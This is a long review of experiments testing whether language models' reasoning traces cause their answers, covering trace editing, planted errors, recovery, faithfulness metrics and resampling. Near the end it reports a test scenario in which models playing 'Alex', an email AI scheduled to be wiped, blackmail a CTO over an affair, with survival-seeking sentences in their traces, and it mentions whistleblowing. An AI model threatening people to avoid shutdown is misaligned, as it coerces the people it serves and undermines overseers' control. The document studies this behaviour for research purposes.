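If low-scoring steps are idle, a model should answer about as well without them. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer again. Accuracy held up well, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces shortened this way. Its average trace on MATH shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (they mistakenly report a 66% reduction), and the model's accuracy stayed at 88%.

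Another experiment tested whether the score reflects a difference inside the model. Zhao and colleagues calculated the difference between the model's average internal activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When a model had reached the right answer despite an error in one step, they added this difference to the activations at that step. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the addition made the answer wrong in 55% of cases, apparently because the model now used the error. A random addition of the same size did so in 4%. In a Llama model, the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%. The score therefore seems to track a real difference in how models process their steps, though more clearly in some models than in others.

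The method probably overstates the number of idle steps, because it relies on forced answers, which can miss the influence of the planning sentences that Bogdan and colleagues identified. Checks are a separate problem, because a check that finds no mistake *should* leave the answer unchanged. The sufficiency test only partly allows for this, since it sets one correct check against a whole series of altered steps, and a model that gives the answer the altered steps lead to has not necessarily ignored the check. It is safer to read the figures of 30% to 60% as the share of steps with almost no immediate effect on a forced answer than as the share that the model could never have used.

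### Whether influence fades along the trace

If a model settled on its answer early and kept writing, the steps that don't affect the answer would tend to come late. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report such a pattern in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took traces that led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. This preference is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, rescaled to make models comparable. If the gap is L with the clean trace and L′ with the corrupted one, the measure is 100 × (L − L′)/|L|. A value of 100 means the preference has disappeared, and a negative value means the model has become more confident in the correct answer.

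Ye and colleagues call the position with the highest average value the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and say that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their results support this only weakly. They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on three tasks. Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70% and 85%. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, two of the models had their horizon at the very last step, so there were no later steps that could contribute less. The researchers also acknowledge that a low value for a late step may mean either that the model doesn't use that step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

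Other studies disagree about which steps have the most influence. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. Von Recum and colleagues found that early edits did more damage, but they let the model continue after the edit, which gives an early error time to spread. A late calculation may matter most to a forced answer because it contains the number that the model is about to give. The studies agree that influence is very uneven, but the evidence so far does not support a general rule that it fades as the reasoning goes on.

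One of Ye and colleagues' results does support the view that a trace can contribute nothing to the answer. Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of the PrOntoQA puzzles, but its average value was −52.5, meaning that its preference for the correct answer grew by about half when the researchers damaged the trace. The two other models lost 21% and 84% of their preference on the same puzzles. Gemma's answers can hardly have depended on the reasoning as written. The growth may have come from deleting the later steps rather than from the corruption itself, but then those steps were making the correct answer less likely.

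### Answers that survive a contradicted step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, made a stronger edit than altering a number by reversing what a step claimed. An agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first answered a set of questions. Khanzadeh then replaced the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one, let the agent continue, and had another model judge how similar the new answer was to the old one. The answer survived in 96% of the science cases, 92% of the general knowledge cases and 20% of the mathematics cases. On a question about global warming, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not causing it, and it still gave practically the same answer as before.

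The exact percentages are doubtful. *Project Ariadne* describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall figure of 77% on 30 traces, which are too few to produce both the 96% and the 92% it reports for two separate fields. It also counts the answer as unfaithful when the agent notices the contradiction and corrects it, which may be what a good reasoner should do.

The contrast between fields is more credible than the percentages because it fits what other researchers found with different models and edits. Lanham and colleagues' model kept its answers to easy science questions and changed its answers to algebra problems. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, corrupting a step in an arithmetic word problem removed about 96% of the preference for the correct answer in two models and 61% in the third. A model can recall a familiar fact in a single step, but it usually needs somewhere to store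 the intermediate results of a long calculation.

### Whether the measures are sound

A critic can accept all of these results and still deny that they show where an answer came from. Lanham and colleagues admitted that they had no independent way of knowing how their model reached its answers, so they could not check whether their scores were accurate. They also pointed out that a post-hoc trace might still happen to be faithful. Other researchers have since tried to evaluate the tests themselves.

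Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested measures of faithfulness by controlling the information in a model. They made two versions of the same model, one with the information that Rihanna is a researcher and the other with the information that she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" fits only the first version. A sound measure of faithfulness should give the fitting explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

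They tried this with two models on four kinds of question, and every measure failed to beat guessing in at least one of the eight combinations. Paraphrasing was the most reliable and did clearly better than chance in five. Filler text was very inconsistent. On fact-checking questions, it favoured the right explanation 82% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% of the time with Gemma-2-9B. None of the measures did significantly better than chance on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

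Zaman and Srivastava also compared scores based on changes in probability with simple verdicts on whether the answer changed. With Qwen2.5-7B, when the explanations for the fact-checking questions were truncated, the scores identified the right explanation 75% of the time and the verdicts only 3%. The 3% looks worse than it is because Zaman and Srivastava count ties as failures, and the verdicts tie whenever the answer survives truncation under both explanations. But a test that usually ends in a tie still cannot distinguish a true explanation from a false one.

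In the main experiments, their own test relied on changing the models' beliefs by putting new information in the prompt, which did not always work. In more than half of the questions about analogies between capitals and countries, the models rated the explanation that was supposed to fit them as less likely than the other one. This suggests that they had not fully taken in the new information.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two reasoning models on questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Four other models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces were faithful, compared with 54.3% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The researchers then blocked each model's access to its trace while it answered and measured how much the answer probabilities shifted, using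 the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with and without the trace. Qwen3-8B had the smaller shift, although it should have had the larger one if the shift measured faithfulness.

The likely reason is that the hint was still in the prompt. A model can openly discuss a hint in its trace and still be able to follow the hint without the trace. Other measures did rank the models correctly, including how well an outside model could predict the answer from the trace alone and how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the trace's internal representation. This is only modest support for those measures, since guessing would rank two models correctly half the time.

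*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven detection methods with human judgement. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers scored each method against these labels using F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful traces and rarely flags a faithful one. Planting errors in the trace worked fairly well on algebra, with an F1 score of 66.7 for traces from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 37.4 for random guessing. On biology questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, the same test scored 15.4, well below the 37.5 for guessing. Shen and colleagues conclude that an edit is informative only when it changes a step the answer depends on. Their labels are open to question, because the experts could see only the text and had to look for signs such as skipped steps. A trace with no such signs may still have played no part in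 the answer.

The tests also give conflicting results. If they all measured the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three small models and the four edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced. Training a model on one edit improved its score on another in two thirds of cases (96 of 144). Training on planted errors, however, lowered the score for paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. A simple explanation is that a model does well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer and does well on planted errors, as Sun and colleagues score them, by changing it. Training that makes a model easier to sway will therefore raise its score on planted errors and may lower its score on paraphrasing.

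Sun and colleagues found more agreement with a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, rather than editing the text, and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this test improved scores on the other measures, most of them based on edits, in 47 of 55 cases. The tests therefore appear to have something in common, though not enough for one to replace another. Sun and colleagues do not claim to show that any of them is valid, and they say no gold standard for faithfulness exists.

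### What is left of the view

Much of this criticism concerns faithfulness, whereas the view that surviving answers did not come from the trace is about whether they depend on it. A test may fail to pick out the true explanation, as Zaman and Srivastava found, and still correctly show that deleting the explanation makes no difference to the answer. Jia and colleagues found that blocking the trace is a poor guide to how faithful the trace is, but they did not find that the models whose answers hardly shifted were relying on their traces.

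One part of the view can be tested without measuring faithfulness. If a model gives the same answers just as often with no trace, it can reach them without one. The ARC Easy results show this for one old model and a set of easy questions. The pruning experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports a similar conclusion about many individual steps in a current model's traces. But a model that can answer without a trace may still use one when it is there, just as someone who knows the way to the station may still follow the signs. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show whether the model used its trace.

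The evidence is clearer when answers do change. On AQuA, the changes are too large and too frequent to be chance, and the traces raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. These results are evidence against the view that traces in general have no effect on the answer, as are all the results for calculation so far. The view is most plausible for questions that the model can answer without any working, and for particular steps within longer traces.

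Even if the chain of thought had no effect on the answer, that would not show that the model fails to respond to reasons, because none of these edits gave it a good reason to change a correct answer. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, which none of these researchers use, the mechanism behind the answer would work directly from the question, and testing it would mean changing the question.

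## The view that rejecting a planted error shows responsiveness

A planted error is a bad reason to change an answer, so a system that responds to reasons should notice the error and keep the right answer. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer after a planted error as a sign that the model had reached its conclusion before reasoning. On the rival view, the same result can show that the model noticed the error and rejected it.

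The case for this view is clearest for a model that follows every edit. Such a model would get the best possible score on a test for dependence on the trace, but it is merely suggestible, like someone who always agrees with the last person to speak. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, which the experimenters do not use, it reacts to whatever the trace contains but is not receptive, because it cannot distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

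Keeping the right answer doesn't show responsiveness by itself, because the model may have ignored the error. A model that rejected every inserted step, true or false, would be no more responsive than one that accepted them all. Supporting the view therefore requires evidence that models can tell errors from true steps, and that they keep the right answer because they detected the error.

### Recovery from local edits

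The most extensive evidence comes from von Recum and colleagues, who tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only problems that all nine had already solved (600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic), so a wrong answer after an edit was unlikely to mean that the problem was too hard. They applied their seven edits at five points in each model's own traces and collected about 2.9 million continuations.

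Two of the edits left the reasoning correct. One paraphrased the whole trace up to that point, and the other added a correct step written by a different model. Two edits inserted noise, either a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters scattered through a step. The other three were misleading: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the first sentence of a trace about an unrelated topic, such as bias in machine learning. The table gives the percentage of continuations in mathematics that still reached the right answer, averaged over the nine models.

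| Edit | 10% of the way through the trace | 90% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| False fact | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Wrong step | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| Random characters | 93.0 | 96.7 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Paraphrase | 86.5 | 96.3 |
| Unrelated opening | 86.2 | 93.5 |

The correct step from another model is a useful baseline because it interrupts the trace without misleading the model. The models recovered from a false fact about as often as from a correct step, and from a wrong step almost as often, so whether the inserted text was true made little difference to the final answer. But eight of the nine models wrote more reasoning after a wrong step than after a correct one. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote 10% more than in its original trace after a wrong step and 1% more after a correct one.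 We would expect this if the models noticed the wrong steps and spent time correcting them. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as in its original trace after either kind of step.

In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the original number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. Partway through R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's trace, the researchers inserted the claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem, and restated the correct relation. It had a good reason to reject the claim, because the claim contradicted the problem.

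However, at least one step labeled wrong was correct. In von Recum and colleagues' example for this same problem, the "wrong" step is that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times that number, which is a correct reading of the problem. A model doesn't need to correct a step like this, so the recovery rate for wrong steps may be too high.

The smallest model had the lowest recovery rate, reaching the right answer after 82% of the wrong steps inserted a tenth of the way through. Most of the larger models recovered from about 97% or more, though the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus did worse than a model half its size. The researchers also had models continue one another's edited traces. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, recovered on 97% of problems when it took over from the smallest model, but the smallest model recovered on only 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B.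 Recovery therefore seems to depend mainly on the model that continues the trace. QwQ-32B still solved 99% of the logic problems after five wrong steps, each followed by a paragraph of its own reasoning. The smallest model solved 63% after one wrong step and 46% after five.

As the table shows, models usually recovered less often from early edits than from late ones, but QwQ-32B recovered from 85% of the early Wikipedia paragraphs and only 77% of the late ones. Irrelevant text also made traces longer, even when models recovered from it. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's traces by more than half on average, and the smallest model's traces became more than seven times as long.

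### What doubt contributes

Von Recum and colleagues attribute much of this recovery to doubt. They had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit suggested that the earlier reasoning contained something wrong or irrelevant. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences did. This share rose after every kind of edit except paraphrase, most sharply after noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer.

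This correlation does not show that doubt causes recovery, so the researchers added the word "Wait" after edits to the logic problems. Adding it after an unrelated opening early in the trace raised the share of problems on which most continuations were correct by 20.5 percentage points. Adding it after a wrong step or a false fact raised that share by only about one point, probably because the models already recovered from nearly all of these edits.

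Doubt is a sign of receptivity only if it is selective, and other models do not doubt selectively. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked four non-reasoning models to state their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. When they made their first mistake, their average confidence that the solution was still on track was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of mistakes in one model and fewer than 2% in the others. Theron then edited the stated confidence, and the models revised their work when the text expressed doubt, whether or not the step before it was wrong. Putting 10% instead of 95% after a faulty step made them 4 to 23 percentage points more likely to recover, but expressing doubt after a correct step lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 23 points.

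The reasoning models in von Recum and colleagues' experiment seem to have been more discriminating, since their doubts rose least after the edits that left the reasoning correct. When the researchers inserted a correct step into the problem about the two-digit number, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait", tried the step on 23, decided it was right, and carried on. A model that questions whatever looks unfamiliar can still count as responding to reasons if it then keeps what is true.

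### Why paraphrase is awkward for the view

A paraphrase gives a model no reason to change its answer, yet paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Paraphrasing a tenth of the way through cut R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's success rate to 81%, compared with 99% after a correct step from another model. After a paraphrase, the models expressed about half the usual doubt, and their reasoning was often much shorter. Three models' traces shrank by about 60%, and four others' by 22% to 44%.

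The paraphrases may have lost some content. When GPT-5.1 compared 100 of the mathematical paraphrases with the originals, it judged 93 to be equivalent. The other seven could explain part of the 18-point fall, but probably not all of it. The amount of rewritten text does not explain the result either. A paraphrase near the end replaces almost the whole trace, yet models recovered from it far more often than from one near the beginning. The damage seems to depend on how much reasoning the model still has to do in the new style.

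Von Recum and colleagues conclude that removing hesitant phrases suppresses checking, which makes reasoning shorter and less accurate. This fits most of the models but not all. QwQ-32B's traces shrank by 44% after paraphrase, yet it still answered 99% correctly. Llama-Nemotron-8B's traces grew to more than three times their original length, but its accuracy fell to 80% after early paraphrases.

Someone who thinks these models respond to reasons could reply that the hesitant phrases are part of the checking process. Removing them would then change the mechanism, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, and a poor result would not be evidence about the original one. This is plausible, but if a change of tone is enough to replace the mechanism, high recovery rates show only that a model responds to reasons when its trace is in its usual style, which would be a rather fragile ability.

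### Right answers with the error left in place

A recovery rate counts every right answer, including those from models that ignored the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate ignoring the error from correcting it. They planted errors in solutions that a model had got right, then sorted the continuations by whether the model followed the error to a wrong answer, corrected it openly, or reached the right answer without mentioning it. On school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, followed the error in 3.9% of cases, openly corrected it in 1.6%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the remaining 94.5%.

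The division between open and silent recoveries is uncertain. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify the continuations, and the share of recoveries it counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Human readers thought the original instructions had led it to count too many corrections as open. By contrast, two people who classified 500 continuations agreed in every case about whether the reasoning model had followed the error.

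Gemma followed errors much more often on harder problems. When the researchers altered numbers in difficult multi-step arithmetic, it followed the error in 64.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the same kinds of change in school mathematics. This is a reason to be cautious about von Recum and colleagues' high rates, because they included only problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve, which must have been fairly easy for the larger models. A reasoner may be more likely to accept a wrong figure when it is hard to check.

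Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found silent recoveries in reasoning models too. GPT-5 wrote reasoning that contained an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and the models continued from it. In 55% to 78% of traces for school mathematics problems, three R1-Distill models ended the trace with a wrong conclusion but then gave the right answer. These models corrected the mistake within the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B did so much more often, correcting 43% of the mistakes in school mathematics problems and 82% of those in competition problems.

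Phan and colleagues think that the silent models detect the error internally. They found a consistent difference between a model's internal activations when it recovered silently and when it simply reported a correct trace. Adding this difference to the activations made models better at finding mistakes. A model might be receptive to an error without showing it in the trace, but it might also solve the problem again while writing its final answer. To rule this out, Phan and colleagues hid the question from the model. They still saw silent recoveries, although the remaining reasoning may have contained enough of the question to solve it. Open correction is much better evidence that a model has rejected a bad reason, but it was rare in the R1-Distill models.

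### Recognition without recovery

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested recognition and recovery separately. They prepared four kinds of text in the style of a trace: rambling with no useful content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and mistaken reasoning about the right question. They first asked R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters whether each text was helpful. They then placed the same text at the start of each model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

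The models were good at recognising the first three kinds, and the largest were nearly perfect at spotting reasoning about an unrelated question. Yet their accuracy fell after every kind of text, by as much as 92% of its original level. When the unrelated reasoning was short, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The same tendency appeared in two other families of models. Telling the models to look out for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped more, especially after mistaken reasoning, but accuracy there still reached only about half its normal level.

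In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without matching reactivity. The models can recognise that a line of thought is irrelevant, but they do not act on this recognition when they are reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar gap in 14 non-reasoning models. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has what Tsui calls a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). The average blind spot was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed but did not use it.

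This reading does not fit planted errors in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The models were poor at identifying mistaken reasoning even when asked to, so the failure there begins with receptivity. The reading also needs a qualification for unrelated text. The researchers examined 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated topic. In 29, it reconsidered at least once, but only to check a detail of what it was doing, and it did not identify that it was answering the wrong question.

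Unlike a weak-willed person, who knows at the time that they should stop, these models apparently did not recognise the problem while reasoning, though they could have if someone had asked. Whether this ability counts as receptivity depends on whether a model uses the same mechanism to answer a direct question about a text as to continue it. If it does, the model has a capacity that it fails to use. If it does not, its reasoning mechanism is not receptive to this kind of reason.

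### Why the two studies disagree

Von Recum and colleagues changed a trace that the model had begun itself, usually by altering a single step. Yang and colleagues supplied the beginning of the trace, and their shortest unrelated text was a tenth as long as a full trace. Von Recum and colleagues object that supplying the beginning is more like attacking the prompt than disturbing the model's own reasoning. The two studies' results are closer where their edits are most alike. When von Recum and colleagues inserted the opening of an unrelated trace 10% of the way through, LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered only 49% of the time, compared with 80% when they inserted it 90% of the way through.

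One possible explanation is that the text was not the model's own. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested this by planting errors in the first 100 tokens of a solution, which either the model being tested or another model had written. An early version of QwQ-32B normally solved 95% of a set of school mathematics problems, but only 66% after an error in its own opening and 24% after an error in the other model's. They found that it often failed to start checking its work when the opening was in an unfamiliar style, which is consistent with the effect of paraphrase. But the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 scored 89% with its own opening and 87% with the other model's, so another model's text does not always prevent recovery.

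Silver and colleagues also found some self-correction in models not specially trained to reason. In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times her normal pay, and the researchers changed the multiplier to 1.5 in the solution. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, noticed that the problem gave a different multiplier, and corrected the rate to $12. But it often missed errors this simple. Across the school mathematics problems, it reached the right answer after 43% of the errors planted in the openings of its own solutions.

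Where a distraction appears may matter even more than who wrote it. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, distracted 15 open models with text that each model had written itself for a different question, so the style was familiar and only the content was out of place. On mathematics problems that every model normally solved, the average success rate fell to 75%. The distraction did the most harm at the start, before the model had written anything about the right question. When the researchers kept the first paragraph of the model's original trace, in which it usually restates the question, 13 of the 15 models recovered more than 83% of the time on average.

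Li and Goyal also found that stronger models were often easier to distract. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on ordinary mathematics tests but recovered only 33% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, which scored much lower, recovered 98% of the time. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces also recovered poorly, even though those traces were all correct. Further reinforcement learning removed this disadvantage. Models therefore seem to learn to recover separately from learning to solve problems. The reasoning models whose traces these researchers edited all date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may recover more often.

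The importance of the first paragraph explains much of the disagreement. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, the models had usually started on the right question before the edit, but in Yang and colleagues' tests they had not. This makes the failures less surprising but doesn't fully excuse them, because the question was still in the prompt. We would expect a person who found a stray page in their notes to reread the question. Many models did not go back to it, although they could tell that the inserted text was irrelevant when asked directly.

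## The view that inserted text does not test the model's own reasoning

Suppose a researcher stops a model halfway through the sum about the pens, writes "the voucher has expired" into its trace, and lets it continue. The model still answers £19. It may have checked the question, found nothing about an expiry date, and rejected the claim. Or it may have been reacting to a sentence unlike anything it would have written at that point. In that case, the result would show how the model handles strange text, which may be quite different from how it reasons when nobody interferes.

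Macar and colleagues raise this objection against much of the earlier research, including Lanham and colleagues' work. They argue that artificial edits can understate or distort a trace's influence, because unfamiliar text can change the model's behaviour and trigger error correction. A planted reason that has no effect might still have had one if the model had generated it unprompted. The objection also applies when planted text has an effect, since the model may have treated it as an instruction from someone else.

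These researchers do not use Fischer and Ravizza's terms, but in those terms their objection is that the edit replaces the mechanism, which must stay the same for the test to be valid. If inserted text starts a different process, the result is not evidence about the model's ordinary reasoning.

### When an edit changes the mechanism

As in human cases, whether the mechanism stays the same depends on how broadly we describe it. The objection fails if the mechanism is just the trained network, because editing the text doesn't change the network. But if the mechanism includes the exact words of the trace, every edit changes it, so no edit could test it. A more useful description, between these two, is the process in which the model writes out reasoning, builds on it or checks it, and answers.

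On this description, who wrote a sentence matters less than how the model continues from it. An inserted sentence leaves the mechanism in place if the model still checks and uses its trace much as it normally does. Researchers can test this by inserting text that should make no difference. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, accuracy stayed high and most traces grew little. Paraphrasing the model's own reasoning, however, halved the usual rate of doubt. By this standard, the paraphrase interfered more than the other model's step did, even though it kept the model's own ideas.

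This standard, which Fischer and Ravizza do not propose, works only for harmless text. A good reason *should* change how the model continues, so a change after a good reason is not evidence that the mechanism has been replaced.

### Resampling a sentence

A researcher can avoid writing the replacement text by having the model write it. Bogdan and colleagues choose a sentence, S, from a finished trace. They delete S and everything after it, then have the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence in place of S. They also have the model continue 100 times from just after S. This gives them two distributions of final answers, one with S and one without it.

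Often T just repeats S in other words, and such a run says little about what happens without S. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the runs in which T differs from S in meaning. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and calculates how similar the two lists are. The run counts if the similarity is below 0.8, the median for pairs of sentences in their data. They then calculate what they call counterfactual importance:

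Importance of S = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the final answer when S stays, A′ is the final answer when the model writes something else, and T ≉ S means that T and S differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is the sum of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over all answers a. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and large if runs without S often give answers that are rare in runs with S.

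Suppose S is "now take off the voucher". With S, the model answers £19 in 90% of runs and £24 in 10%. When the model rewrites S, 80 of the 100 new sentences mean the same as S, and those runs give the same 90–10 split. The other 20 runs begin differently, perhaps by asking whether the voucher applies, and they split evenly between £19 and £24. The importance of S, calculated from these 20 runs, is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the researcher had included all 100 runs, 82% of the answers would have been £19 and the divergence would have been only 0.03, because most of the new sentences repeat S.

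Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a model that was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model began working towards 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily. In the thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the rise, because it had not yet done the conversion. It eventually calculated 19, noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic, and worked out that the leading zero does not count. The model had produced both the mistake and the reason for rejecting it, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the correction.

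To check their results, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's access to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. In 19 of 20 traces, pairs of sentences that were strongly linked under one method tended to be strongly linked under the other. The average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. As they point out, blocking access also puts the model in an unfamiliar state, so the check gives their results modest support.

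The filter is also rather crude. Software may rate "the voucher is valid" and "the voucher is not valid" as similar because they share nearly all their words, even though they lead to different sums. The method also doesn't fully handle cases where either of two sentences would have been enough to produce the answer, since removing one leaves the answer unchanged.

### Doubts a model would have had and doubts it would not

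Macar and colleagues used resampling to compare on-policy and off-policy edits. In their main scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the threat, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at the five most influential points in each trace. They also ran a similar experiment on whistleblowing.

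The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from a different trace by the same model, so text can be off-policy even when the model wrote it. For the on-policy edits, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose those with the meaning they wanted.

Off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, with most effects close to zero. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The results were similar at randomly chosen points in the trace. This is the best evidence for the objection, because both kinds of sentence expressed the same general idea, such as doubt, but a researcher who used only handwritten doubts would have concluded that doubt hardly matters.

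The immediate effects differed less. Macar and colleagues classified what happened in the text just around each insertion and repeated the experiment on competition mathematics. The table omits cases where the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect (%) | Blackmail: plan changed (%) | Mathematics: no effect (%) | Mathematics: plan changed (%) |
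|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| From the same model, another trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. The large difference appeared only in the final decision. Perhaps the models briefly changed their plans and then returned to blackmail, which would fit the error correction that Macar and colleagues suspect. In mathematics, models were less likely to ignore a handwritten sentence than a resampled one. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Because so many edit tests use mathematics, this result limits how much of the earlier research the objection can undermine.

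The on-policy sentences may also have worked better because they made better points. In one trace, the model correctly noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. The researchers added "Actually, I'm not sure about this", but there was nothing to be unsure about, and the model carried on. In another, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", identified a real weakness in that idea, and the model dropped it and considered writing to the board instead. A system that responds to reasons should give more weight to a relevant doubt than to an irrelevant one, whoever wrote it.

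Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. So making the words more probable is apparently not enough to match the effect of resampling. A fairer comparison would use off-policy and on-policy sentences that make the same specific point and differ only in wording.

### Ideas that come back

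Removing a sentence does not always remove the idea. If a researcher deletes "now take off the voucher", the model may write "I mustn't forget the £5 discount" two sentences later and still answer £19. The deleted sentence then looks unimportant, although the model needed the idea to reach its answer.

Macar and colleagues measure this tendency, which they call resilience. After the model has rewritten the trace from the deleted sentence onwards, software finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the old one. If the two are similar enough, the model rewrites the trace again from there. This continues until the idea no longer appears or the process reaches a set limit, and the number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. The researchers then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns. If the original sentence was at position i, and Tⱼ is the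 new sentence at position j, the formula becomes:

Importance++ of S = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

They applied this to traces from four reasoning models that had chosen blackmail. Sentences expressing a wish to survive, such as "My primary goal is survival," were the least resilient of any kind, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them completely gave a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if two outcomes were initially equally likely. Inserting such sentences also made almost no difference, even when they were on-policy. Plans, such as emailing Kyle to threaten him with exposure, had more influence.

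The method itself partly produces the result for plans. A continuation that never includes a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail, whether or not the original sentence caused anything. The same bias would tend to exaggerate the importance of sentences about survival, because a model that chooses blackmail will often mention survival somewhere. This makes the very small effect found for those sentences more convincing.

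But removing the statement does not necessarily remove the reason, because the model could still read about the wipe in the emails. The threat could have influenced it even if the trace never mentioned survival. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and do not treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part. To find out whether the wipe was the model's reason for blackmail, a researcher would have to change the emails so that nobody planned to wipe Alex, and see whether the blackmail stopped.

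### Influences that build up gradually

Resampling can also reveal influences that no single sentence contains. In the experiment with hints described earlier, the share of wrong answers matching the hint usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues placed more of the trace after the question without the hint. The hint seems to have affected many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

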